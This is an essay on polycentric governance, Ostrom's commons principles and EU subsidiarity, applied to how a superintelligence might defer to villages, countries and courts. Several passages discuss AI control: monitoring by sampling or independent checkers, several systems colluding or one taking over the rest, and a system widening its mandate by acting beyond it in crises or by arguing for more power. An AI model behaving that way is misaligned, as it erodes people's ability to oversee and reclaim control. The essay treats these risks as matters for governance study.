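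In a polycentric system, towns have authority in their own right, whereas a government that decentralises hands some authority to its towns and can take it back.

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist married to Vincent, tested the case for Gargantua. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared police departments in Indianapolis, Chicago and St. Louis, and others repeated the work in Grand Rapids and Nashville. They found no large, centralised department that outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods across their range of measures. Ostrom's group also studied 80 metropolitan areas and found that two departments rarely provided the same service to the same people. Metropolitan areas were more efficient when many departments patrolled the streets and only a few ran radio communications and crime laboratories.

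A small town can buy laboratory work from a larger producer and switch producers if it is dissatisfied. A town could use a superintelligence in the same way, deciding what it wanted without building its own system. But much of the town's power over a producer comes from the threat to leave, and if there were only one superintelligence, the town would have no alternative to switch to.

### A fishery and eight principles

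In *Governing the Commons*, Elinor Ostrom (1990) studied common-pool resources, such as fishing grounds and irrigation canals. It is hard to keep people from using these resources, and whatever one person takes is no longer available to others. The biologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that users trapped in this situation would ruin the resource unless someone outside the group stopped them. Ostrom looked for cases in which the users had prevented this themselves.

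One of her examples is the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about 100 fishers competed for the best spots in the early 1970s, sometimes violently. Members of the local cooperative spent more than a decade working out a better system. Every September the fishers list everyone with a licence, name all the usable sites and draw lots for them. Each boat then moves one site east every day until January, and one site west every day from January to May, so everyone has an equal chance at the migrating fish. The sites are far enough apart that one boat's nets don't block another's catch.

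The system needs no inspectors because a fisher whose turn it is at a good site will be there at dawn and will notice anyone who has taken it. The other fishers support him because they want the same protection when their own turns come. They have easily settled the few violations at the local coffeehouse.

Ostrom and her colleagues collected many such cases, including some that had lasted for centuries and others that had failed. She first looked for particular rules that the successful groups shared. The team found 27 rules for who could use a resource and 112 for what users could do, but no specific rule was consistently associated with success. She then looked for more general features, and inferred eight "design principles" by comparing the cases that had lasted with those that had collapsed. The fishers and farmers didn't necessarily have these principles in mind.

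### How well the principles have held up

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 studies relevant to these principles and took 77 separate cases from them. They split three of the principles in two because the halves turned out to matter separately. For each principle, they counted how often successful groups followed it and failed groups did not, and the table treats both kinds of case as fitting the principle.

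| Principle | Cases that fit | Cases that don't |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is clear who may use the resource | 53 | 10 |
| It is clear where the resource begins and ends | 29 | 13 |
| 2. Rules suit local conditions | 25 | 5 |
| Users' benefits are in proportion to what they contribute | 20 | 2 |
| 3. Most people under the rules can help to change them | 36 | 13 |
| 4. Somebody monitors the users and the resource | 50 | 13 |
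| The monitors are users or answer to them | 35 | 3 |
| 5. Penalties start small and rise | 25 | 11 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply nearby | 32 | 10 |
| 7. Governments accept the users' right to organise | 35 | 16 |
| 8. Small groups belong to larger ones that handle larger problems | 34 | 17 |

Accountable monitoring had the strongest support. Of the 28 groups whose monitors answered to the users, 27 succeeded, compared with two of the ten whose monitors did not. Nesting, the principle that matters most for dividing authority between levels, had the weakest support and was the only principle that missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Of the 31 successful groups, 27 belonged to a larger structure, but so did 13 of the 20 groups that failed.

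These counts can't prove that the principles cause success. Many case reports covered only some of the principles, and the cases were not a random sample. A community's success or failure can also affect which principles it follows. A study of 95 community-managed forests in India found that villages with guards had worse forests, apparently because people hired guards when their forest was already in trouble.

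The review also records criticisms. Some scholars found the boundary principle too rigid, because herders in dry parts of Africa share overlapping pastures and renegotiate access when the rains fail. Others pointed out that a few powerful families may make the decisions even in a village that has an assembly on paper. Michael Taylor and Sara Singleton thought successful groups lasted because their members were vulnerable to one another, and that the principles described the results of that vulnerability. If they are right, a superintelligence might weaken such groups just by providing for everyone. A fisher who could get all the fish he wanted from a machine would have little reason to go to the coffeehouse.

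Scale is a more serious limit. Ostrom chose resources that lay within one country and had 50 to 15,000 people who depended heavily on them. She also excluded cases where users could do major harm to outsiders. So her evidence doesn't cover the decisions that most need a wider level of authority, such as whether to cool the planet. Cox and colleagues did not analyse larger systems either, though they think some of the principles, including fair sharing of burdens and ways to settle disputes, could plausibly apply to them. The largest commons have a discouraging record. Countries agreed on a climate treaty in 1992, but global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half.

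### Turning the principles into rules for deference

Ostrom's list of common-pool resources includes mainframe computers, because two people cannot use the same processing time. A superintelligence's computing capacity would be the same kind of resource, however large it was. Her principles could therefore apply to sharing that capacity as well as to deciding whose instructions the superintelligence should follow.

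**Boundaries.** Every community would need a list of the matters it could give instructions on and, for each matter, a list of the members who could give them. Speakers of the valley's dialect could give instructions about their school from wherever they lived, but only residents could do so about the empty mill. The African pastures suggest how to handle shared matters. A group there has first claim to its home territory, but others may use it in certain seasons. Similarly, the village could run its own dam in normal years, but in a drought the farmers downstream would gain a right to a minimum flow. Everyone would have to agree beforehand what counts as a drought, perhaps by choosing a reading on a rain gauge, so that neither side could declare one when it was convenient.

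**Fair shares.** Farmers in New Mexico's irrigation communities normally receive water and owe maintenance work in proportion to their land. When water is scarce, the rule changes so that everybody has enough to survive. The maintenance duty would mean little if machines did all the maintenance. An emergency rule would still be useful, since a hospital's request to a superintelligence should not have to wait behind a neighbouring town's request for help designing a festival. Communities could also bear the costs that their instructions impose on others, as the village would by compensating the farmers when it closes its gates.

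To follow the valley's decisions, the superintelligence has to know who speaks for the valley. If it obeyed whoever held the password, a coup would be very easy. It should act only on instructions that came through a procedure the members can change, and it could confirm a surprising instruction with a random sample of them. A few powerful families could still control the procedure, so this would not prevent every abuse. Ostrom, in a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), expects policies made by a local elite to benefit mainly the elite.

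**Monitoring.** The villagers can see whether the dam's gates are open but not why the system opened them, so a superintelligence is much harder to monitor than a fisher. This is true even if it means well, because it could misunderstand an instruction or somebody in the capital could secretly alter the system. If it misapplied one instruction in 1,000, a monitor who checked 300 at random would have a 26 percent chance of finding a mistake, and would have to check about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance. Villagers would probably need another AI system to do the checking.

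It matters who employs the checker. In Nepal's Jylachitti Forest, households paid two guards themselves and supervised their work. Local authorities paid the guards at nearby Dhulikhel, where people were beginning to cut too much timber. By this reasoning, the village should choose, pay and be able to dismiss whoever checks the system. A checker employed by the ministry or by the company that ran the system would be more like the Dhulikhel guards.

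**Penalties.** Ostrom was surprised by how small the first penalties were in successful groups, often far less than a person could gain by cheating. She came to see them as a way to let an offender, who may have made an honest mistake, know that people have noticed and still trust him. If the valley told the superintelligence to block a neighbouring town's broadcasts, the response could start with a refusal and a public notice. After repeated attempts, the valley could owe compensation, and then need someone else's agreement for its instructions about communications for a period. No penalty should cut off the valley's water or medicine.

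The penalties that restrain fishers, such as losing a boat or the respect of others at the coffeehouse, might not restrain a superintelligence. People could instead undo its actions, restrict the matters it handles, go back to an earlier version or switch it off. But if one system ran every hospital on Earth, switching it off could kill so many people that nobody would dare to do it. If each community had its own separate system, a community could shut its system down and ask its neighbours for help.

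A superintelligence could hear a million small disputes at once and could probably settle most of them before the people involved had met, but it shouldn't judge complaints about itself. If a village claims that the system closed its irrigation gates against instructions, people from both sides should hear the case, with independent experts to explain the records. They should also keep their decisions where the system cannot alter them, because the decisions may be needed for a long time. New Mexico's irrigators still share water under agreements that territorial courts approved more than a century ago.

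**The right to organise.** Ostrom describes how governments in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India took over forests that villages had looked after for generations. The new agencies couldn't afford enough foresters, and paid them so badly that many took bribes. Forests that had been closed to outsiders became open to anyone. This warning would apply much less to a government with a superintelligence, which wouldn't have this shortage of staff, but the villagers would still have a claim to go on looking after the forest.

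Outside recognition also affects how a community makes its own decisions. If outvoted members can always persuade an outside official to overturn the result, the community can only act when everyone agrees. A superintelligence that everyone could reach would make such appeals much easier. It should help a member of the valley who invokes the minimum guarantee, such as a girl who wants to leave, but refuse to overturn the vote about the mill for someone who merely lost it.

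On large irrigation systems, one set of rules may divide the water among the main canals and another among the farmers along each canal. For the dam, a river authority could decide how much water must leave the village, and the village could decide when to open its gates. The superintelligence would reject the river authority's instructions about the gates as long as enough water reached the farmers. The authority could take over only if the village could not meet its quota even with the superintelligence's help, not merely because the authority could meet it more cheaply. Villages could also deal with each other directly, without a higher body, which Cox and colleagues would also count as nesting.

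### One system or several

These rules could divide authority quite precisely on paper, but if one system carried out every instruction, the village, the river authority and the country would resemble departments of a single organisation. Each would have authority only as long as the system, or whoever controlled it, recognised it. The fishers at Alanya can enforce their rota because each has a boat. A village could test its independence by asking whether it could still open its gates by hand if the system refused.

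Sharing one system would also create a single point of failure. Suppose 100 towns each have a 1 percent chance of losing their system in a given year. The average loss is one town a year whether they share one system or have 100 separate ones. If separate systems fail independently, a town that loses its own can usually get help from the other 99. But if the towns share one system, there is a 1 percent chance each year that all 100 lose it at once, leaving nobody nearby to help.

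Running a separate copy of the system for each town would protect against a broken machine but not against a flaw that all the copies shared. Shared flaws would also weaken checking. If three systems built separately by different groups each had an independent 80 percent chance of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one would detect it would be 99.2 percent. Three copies of the same system might all miss it for the same reason, so the chance could stay near 80 percent.

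Several systems could fight one another, or the strongest could take over the others. They could also cooperate against the people they were supposed to serve, especially if the same company had trained them all. Like the twenty nations that could each cool the planet, they would have to watch one another well enough to stop the first to attack, which is possible only if the defenders have the advantage or outnumber the attacker.

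The police studies suggest a compromise. Most services that affect people directly could come from systems that towns control, while a few larger producers do the work that benefits from scale, such as training the models. The few dangerous acts that humanity as a whole should decide on could require approval from several independently built systems, each answering to a different group of countries. If approval from any four of five systems were enough, one faulty system could not block an urgent act.

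For the arrangement to be polycentric, people would have to build these separate systems before any one of them became strong enough to stop the others from being built. A single superintelligence that deferred to people could help create its own rivals if they asked it to, but they would have to trust it to build something that could check it.

### Communities with their own AI

*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo et al., 2025) takes up parts of this idea. It compares society to a patchwork quilt rather than a single pattern that everybody must accept. What counts as appropriate behaviour varies between communities, so an AI system would follow different norms in different places. Shared ways of learning, adapting and settling conflicts hold the communities together, like the stitching in a quilt. Leibo and colleagues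 reject the charge of relativism because people can rigorously study which of these shared methods work.

This resembles Ostrom's finding that successful groups had very different rules but similar underlying features. The weakness is that Leibo and colleagues want above all to prevent conflicts from spiralling out of control. That goal justifies stopping the valley from fighting its neighbours, but a valley whose elders have frightened everyone into obedience may have no conflict at all, so the quilt would need another rule for the girl who wants to leave.

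In *6-Pack of Care*, Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, and Caroline Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI propose something closer to separate systems (Tang and Green, 2025). Their six design principles are based on care ethics, a branch of moral philosophy that starts from people's relationships and needs. The last principle describes AI as a shared good that exists "of, by, and for" communities, in the words of the institute's *Civic AI*. On a personal website, Tang objects to the usual picture of a single superintelligent system that somebody aligns with human values once and for all.

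In *Civic AI*, Tang and Green imagine many small systems instead of a superintelligence, each of which a community can own, inspect, correct and switch off. They call each one a Kami, after the spirits of particular places in Japanese tradition. A valley's Kami might look after its records and its mill but have no authority over the next valley. Owning the Kami and being able to switch it off would give residents accountable monitoring, which had the best support in Ostrom's cases. Inspection would be harder because few villages have anyone who could examine an AI system, and most would have to hire someone they trusted.

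Tang's main result comes from a different kind of experiment, in which Taiwan brought citizens together to discuss what to do about scam advertisements that impersonated real people, with AI helping to run the discussion. In a March 2026 talk, Tang (2026) said that 85 percent of the participants endorsed the main proposals, that the rest could live with them, and that impersonation scam advertisements fell by 94 percent within a year. Those are Tang's own figures, and without a comparison group it's hard to separate the effect of the discussion from that of the enforcement that followed, or of scammers moving elsewhere.

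The result is still encouraging for large groups, because the participants were making proposals for a whole country, which has far more people than the 15,000 in Ostrom's largest cases. It is evidence that AI can help citizens reach an agreement they can enforce. It doesn't show whether a village can control its own AI system, or what happens when the village and the country give their systems contradictory instructions.

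A small local system could also be much weaker than the central one. Ostrom's fishers had roughly equal boats, so none of them could ignore the rest. If the capital had a superintelligence and the valley had only a modest Kami, the capital could predict the valley's objections, and its system could probably persuade the residents to give up the Kami. The valley could hire a system as capable as the capital's to advise it and check the capital's instructions, while using the Kami for its own affairs. It would then depend on that system's supplier, so it would need at least two suppliers to choose from.

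## Who decides which level a matter belongs to?

Somebody has to apply any rule for allocating decisions. Suppose a village and its country give a superintelligence contradictory instructions about a dam, and the rule lets the village decide unless its choice seriously harms outsiders. Somebody has to judge whether the losses of the farmers downstream are serious. The village will probably keep control of its dam if it is the judge and lose it if the country is. People could adopt a further rule about who judges, but somebody would have to apply that rule too, and whoever applied the last rule would in effect decide who controls the dam.

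### Choosing the judge can choose the answer

Burbidge (2017), in *The inherently political nature of subsidiarity*, finds this difficulty in the principle itself. Its defenders praise local people's ability to decide for themselves, but they use a general theory to determine which decisions are local, and they treat that theory as neutral. Whoever applies the theory, rather than local people, then settles who decides. Whoever ranks the aims of schooling has a similar power, because subsidiarity cannot rank them, as Follesdal concedes. Burbidge would make the theory part of ordinary politics, so that citizens could always challenge it.

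Barber points out in *The Limits of Subsidiarity* that people can't always decide democratically who gets to vote. When a region wants to secede, the result may depend on whether the region or the whole country votes, and a vote on that question would need voters too. Suppose 800 of the valley's 1,000 voters oppose AI tutors, while 700,000 of the country's million voters want every child to have one. A vote in the valley would keep the tutors out, and a national vote would bring them in. If people first vote on which level should decide, most will probably choose the level that agrees with them, so a valley vote would probably leave the decision to the valley and a national vote would probably leave it to the country.

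In practice the regress stops when enough people accept somebody's rulings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that a legal system ultimately rests on its officials' practice of treating certain sources as law. In a constitutional crisis, each judge and police officer has to choose whom to obey, and their choices can slowly settle the matter. A superintelligence that ran the police and the courts' records would make one choice for the whole country, and its builders would already have determined that choice, perhaps without noticing, when they decided which instruction it treats as final.

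### The highest level and Europe's yellow cards

The best argument for letting the highest level decide is that only it includes everyone with an interest in the answer, for example both the villagers and the farmers. Barber also thinks continuing supervision from above is sometimes right, as in Northern Ireland, where a deeply divided society might struggle to govern itself without it. The danger is that the highest level would be ruling on its own claim to power.

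In the European Union, national parliaments can complain that a proposed law breaches subsidiarity, and the European Commission, which proposes the laws, rules on the complaint. According to the Commission's *Subsidiarity control mechanism*, each of the 27 national parliaments has two votes and can send a reasoned opinion, a formal objection on grounds of subsidiarity, within eight weeks. If the objections represent a third of the votes, or a quarter for laws on justice and security, the Commission must review its proposal and give reasons for keeping, changing or withdrawing it, a procedure known as the yellow card.

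The parliaments raise an orange card when their objections to an ordinary law reach a majority of the votes. The Commission can still keep its proposal, but a majority of the European Parliament or 55 percent of the national governments' votes in the Council can then stop it. The parliaments have raised a yellow card three times but never an orange one. The table adds vote counts from Kreilinger (2016) for 2012 and 2013.

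| Year | Proposal | Votes against (votes needed) | Did the Commission find a breach? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Rules on the right to strike ("Monti II") | 19 (18) | No | The Commission withdrew it |
| 2013 | A European Public Prosecutor's Office | 18 (14) | No | Twenty countries set up the office in 2017 without the rest |
| 2016 | Pay for workers posted abroad | 22 (19) | No | It became law in 2018 |

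The Commission withdrew the 2012 proposal because it expected too little support from the governments and the European Parliament, so even that success for the national parliaments wasn't a ruling in their favour. Objectors did better in the public prosecutor case, because countries that disliked the office could stay out of it.

Three rulings in its own favour don't prove that the Commission was biased. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, cites the legal scholars Fabbrini and Granat, who found that the objections to Monti II were mostly about whether it was a good law rather than who should make it. If so, the Commission may have been right to reject them. But *The early warning system and the Monti II regulation* argues for a political reading of the procedure, and Burbidge's argument supports one too. It is hard to say whether strikes are a national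 matter without some view of what the right to strike is for.

Parliaments don't use the procedure much. In 2024 they sent the Commission 252 opinions, and only 14 objected on grounds of subsidiarity, according to the European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025). In 2025 they sent 453, 90 of them about the Union's next long-term budget, according to The Brussels Times' *EU parliaments submit record opinions as subsidiarity debate intensifies in 2025*. They seem to find it more useful to argue about what the Union does than about whether it should act.

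A superintelligence could remove the problem of the eight-week deadline by writing a well-argued objection for every parliament, or every town council, within an hour. But the Commission could use its own system to predict which parliaments would object and adjust a proposal until the objections fell one vote short of the threshold. Even if the objections reached the threshold, the Commission would still judge them.

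### Courts that look up and courts that look down

An independent court could hear both sides, explain its decisions and follow its earlier ones, so people would know roughly what to expect. The Court of Justice of the European Union has been able to enforce subsidiarity since 1993, but it doesn't appear to have annulled any law for breaching it. It has annulled laws for other reasons. In 2000, for example, it struck down a ban on tobacco advertising because the treaty articles the Union had relied on did not cover it.

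In subsidiarity cases, the EU's Court of Justice asks little more than whether lawmakers could reasonably have thought that Europe-wide action would work better. When mobile phone companies challenged a cap on the price of calls made abroad, the Court accepted in 2010 that wholesale and retail prices were closely enough connected for the Union to regulate both. In 2015 it rejected Estonia's challenge to new accounting rules and held that subsidiarity does not limit the Union's powers according to the situation of any one member state, so a single community could not win there by arguing that its own circumstances were different.

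Judges defer partly because they cannot check the forecasts behind a law. A superintelligence could check them, but this would probably favor the higher level, because the superintelligence would so often forecast that central action works better. Judges would instead have to ask whether the lower level could manage the matter with the same help from a superintelligence.

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is separate from the European Union and hears complaints against 46 countries, often defers to national governments. The latitude it gives them, called the margin of appreciation, owes much to the case of Richard Handyside, the British publisher of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish guide for pupils that included a chapter on sex. London police seized copies in 1971, and a court fined him. The book was on sale in much of Europe, but the Strasbourg judges nevertheless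 ruled against Handyside in 1976, because countries had no common idea of morals and national authorities were in "direct and continuous contact with the vital forces of their countries." They added that the margin came with supervision by their own court.

The margin shrinks when more is at stake for the individual. In 1981 the Court ruled against a law in Northern Ireland that made sex between men a crime, because it intruded on a most intimate part of private life. A superintelligence would weaken the reason the judges gave in Handyside's case, since it could know British opinion as well as any British magistrate. But countries would still disagree about morals, and would still have a claim to settle moral questions for themselves.

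But the Court gives this margin to governments. In 2006 it rejected a complaint by the Konrads, a German couple who wanted to teach their children at home for religious reasons. German law required the children to attend school, and European countries had no common position on home education, so the Court left the matter to Germany. The Court deferred to a more local body than itself, but that body was the government of 80 million people, in a dispute with one family.

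### Powers on loan

The Court of Justice and the courts of the member states disagree about who has the last word. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasons that the member states have only lent powers to the Union, so German judges may check whether the Union has gone beyond them. The German court had claimed this right since 1993 and first used it to rule against the Union in May 2020, in a case about the European Central Bank's purchases of government bonds. The Court of Justice had approved the purchases in 2018. The German judges held that both the bank and the Court of Justice had exceeded their powers, because neither had properly weighed the economic side effects of the purchases.

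That ruling concerned proportionality, which limits how far the Union may go, rather than subsidiarity, but it raised the same dispute over who has the last word. The judges gave the bank three months to justify the purchases. It supplied documents that satisfied the German parliament, and the purchases went on. In 2021 the Commission opened proceedings against Germany, then dropped them after the German government declared that it accepted the primacy of Union law. Neither court withdrew its claim to the last word, and Europe has gone decades without settling the question. Both sides had reasons to avoid a final break, and each could delay, negotiate and interpret. A superintelligence that received both rulings at once would need to know which one to follow.

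Barber uses the term confederalism for an arrangement in which states lend powers to a higher body and can take them back. The higher body then has a reason to use those powers well, because it can lose them. Britain took its powers back by leaving the European Union in 2020, but it had kept its own courts, tax officials and diplomats. A valley that had let a superintelligence run everything for thirty years might still have the right to take its powers back, but nobody there might know how to use them.

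If the lowest level lends power upward but keeps the last word, it can abuse that position against its partners and its own citizens. The village might withdraw from a water agreement during a drought, when the farmers depend on it. In 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parts of the European Union's treaties conflicted with the Polish constitution. The European Court of Human Rights had already found fault with the tribunal's composition. The ruling helped the government resist European judgments about the independence of Polish courts.

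It is also unclear which level is the lowest. If the valley may take back the authority it lent to the country, a family could claim the right to take back the authority it lent to the valley, and a teenager could claim the same from her family. Somebody has to decide whether the valley, the family or the teenager is the original lender.

The legal scholar Joseph Weiler proposed a council of judges from the national constitutional courts, led by the president of the Court of Justice, to rule on the limits of the European Union's powers. A panel for the valley and its country could have three judges from each and move a matter to the country only if four agreed, so the country would have to persuade at least one of the valley's judges. This would poorly protect a girl whom the elders had locked up, so rights such as her right to leave would have to be outside the panel's power.

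### A fixed list

A list that assigns each matter to a level, and is hard to amend, seems to need no judge. Under the European treaties, for example, trade policy with the rest of the world belongs to the Union, and the content of school lessons belongs to the member states. Such a list protects best against gradual change, because nobody can move a matter to another level for short-term convenience.

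But a matter may fall under two headings. The Union's list includes monetary policy for the countries that use the euro, while economic policy mostly stays with the states. When the European Central Bank buys government bonds, it affects the money supply and also makes borrowing cheaper for governments. The two courts disagreed about the bonds even though the list was clear. AI tutors would raise the same difficulty. They are part of schooling, which belongs to the states, but they are also products, and the Union's AI Act already regulates some educational uses of AI as high-risk.

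Mistakes in a list are also hard to correct. In late 2024, representatives of the national parliaments recommended lowering the threshold for a yellow card. Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change* reports the Commission's reply that this would require changing the treaties. All 27 member states would have to ratify the change.

### The superintelligence as judge

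A superintelligence could classify thousands of matters consistently and trace the effects of each. If it deferred in good faith, it would not be trying to enlarge a ministry or please voters. People might be happy to let it decide many routine questions, such as which of two water districts should repair a pipe.

On a contested matter, the superintelligence would know what each level was going to choose. It would know, for example, that the valley would ban the tutors and the country would bring them in. By choosing the level, it would choose the result, and so it would no longer be deferring to anybody. People could order it to apply fixed criteria and ignore the result, but they would first have to rank the aims behind those criteria themselves.

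Rost examines a more modest arrangement, "bounded superintelligent authority," in which a system far more capable than any human institution would have a defined role, such as checking whether countries keep to a treaty. National and local governments would keep every power they hadn't explicitly delegated. Human institutions could override, suspend or dissolve the system's role, and would have to renew it at regular intervals. Rost assumes that the system at least tries to fulfil its mandate, but he still expects the mandate to grow in three ways and suggests a remedy for each.

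| How the mandate grows | Rost's remedy |
|---|---|
| Legislatures see how well the system performs and vote to give it more | A constitution that is hard to change |
| In a crisis the system acts beyond its mandate, succeeds, and gets approval afterwards | Rules for crises, agreed in advance |
| Problems overlap, and the system extends its work in the name of coordination | Independent judges of where its mandate ends |

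Rost tests the arrangement on six dimensions and finds structural failures on four. He thinks two of these need new political theory, such as an account of what it means to contest the decisions of an agent that nobody can out-argue. He is more hopeful about limiting the growth of the mandate because, although the design problem is hard, lawyers and political scientists already know how to draw boundaries and have independent bodies enforce them.

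### Would the remedies hold?

Existing institutions rarely face an agent that can correctly show that each extension of its powers would help. The trouble comes from what such a demonstration leaves out. If every step were an improvement with everything counted, all the steps together would be too, and it would be hard to see what people had to fear.

Suppose a community can transfer 20 powers to the system, and each transfer makes life better by 10 units. Each also lowers by 5 percentage points the chance that people could regain control if the system went badly wrong. If there is a 5 percent chance that it will, and failing to regain control would mean a loss of 10,000 units, the expected loss from each transfer is

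0.05 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 25.

All 20 transfers would bring a visible gain of 200 and a hidden expected loss of 500. They are worth making only if the chance of serious failure is below 2 percent. An honest system would include its own estimate of that chance in its demonstration, but a flaw in the system might also distort the estimate, so people need another source for it.

**Hard-to-change constitutions** let people bind themselves in advance, so nobody has to win an argument with the system later. But voters who have watched the system succeed for twenty years can amend even a rigid constitution. Rigid constitutions also delay transfers that people badly need, such as handing over the valley's dangerous waterworks. I think Rost's requirement of regular renewal is the better protection, provided that people can realistically refuse to renew. The village could run its dam without the system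 for a month each year, so that somebody still knows how.

**Rules for crises**, written in advance, would probably work best. Rost describes the Roman dictators, who received full authority in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the military threat and resigned after sixteen days. Later emergency powers have often lasted much longer because they were easier to grant than to end. A superintelligence could help people write the rules by describing thousands of possible crises. The rules could also forbid any vote on making an emergency power permanent until a year after it had lapsed, when people were no longer frightened or grateful. The rules would be much less useful in a crisis that lasted a decade.

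**Independent judges** are the weakest of the three remedies. Rost argues that several checks on a superintelligence would fail together because they all require overseers who can evaluate what it does. A judge deciding whether it has stayed within its limits needs that ability too. If the system claimed that the valley's lessons affected the national power grid, the judge could hardly test the claim without another system of similar ability. Rost admits that the limits must hold even when the system can show that exceeding them would do good, and that this leads back to the unsolved problem of building a system that accepts correction. His hopeful classification therefore depends on solving that problem.

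A judge could avoid part of the difficulty by asking only whether people had given the matter to the system, in the ordinary meaning of the words they used. Doubtful matters would stay where they were. A judge needs no special ability to read a mandate this way. Some useful extensions of the mandate would have to wait until people voted for them, and the system could use that time to try to persuade them. This is a reason to let it answer questions about extending its own mandate but not campaign for an extension.

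### The valley's tutors before five judges

Suppose the valley's council bans AI tutors, although the national parliament has promised one to every child. Twelve of the valley's 300 families want a tutor at home. In another family, a 14-year-old girl wants one but her parents refuse.

| Who settles the level | Tutors in the valley's school? | Tutors for the twelve families? | A tutor for the girl? |
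|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity as a whole | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| The valley, as lender of its powers | No | No | No |
| Each family, as lender of its powers | No, while most families agree | Yes | No |
| A court like the one in Strasbourg | Yes, because it defers to the country | Yes | Yes |
| A list that gives schools to communities and home life to families | No | Yes | No, unless it mentions her |
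| The superintelligence | Depends on which aim comes first | Probably | Depends on which aim comes first |

Humanity as a whole would hardly consider the valley. It would probably adopt a general rule for children everywhere, and most people would see no harm in a tutor. The Strasbourg approach gives the same result for a different reason. The court leaves the matter to the country, as it did when the Konrads wanted to teach their children at home. If the country's parliament had sided with the valley, the court would probably have let the ban stand.

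Almost every judge would let the twelve families have their tutors. Only the valley, ruling on its own powers, clearly refuses. Its best argument is that tutored children would bring the outside world into the classroom every morning. They would, but by refusing the tutors the council would be using its control of a school to decide what happens in private homes.

The girl's case is harder because the powers that protect families from the valley also protect her parents against her claims. Barber thinks a state may let families decide how to educate their children, but not whether to educate them. Somebody outside the family therefore has to judge whether the valley's school still provides an education, and neither the valley nor the country should do that alone.

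A mixed arrangement could handle all three questions. The list would let the valley decide about the school and families decide about home lessons. A panel of judges from the valley and the country would decide whether the school met a minimum standard, and the superintelligence would report how the pupils were doing without recommending a verdict. If they were learning enough to live decently elsewhere, the school could stay free of AI tutors. The girl could still have one, because children would gain a right to schooling at about 14 that the panel could not take away. Burbidge demands that people remain free to challenge the criteria, so the panel would hear the case again, perhaps after ten years, when it could ask the girl, by then 24, what she thought of the school.
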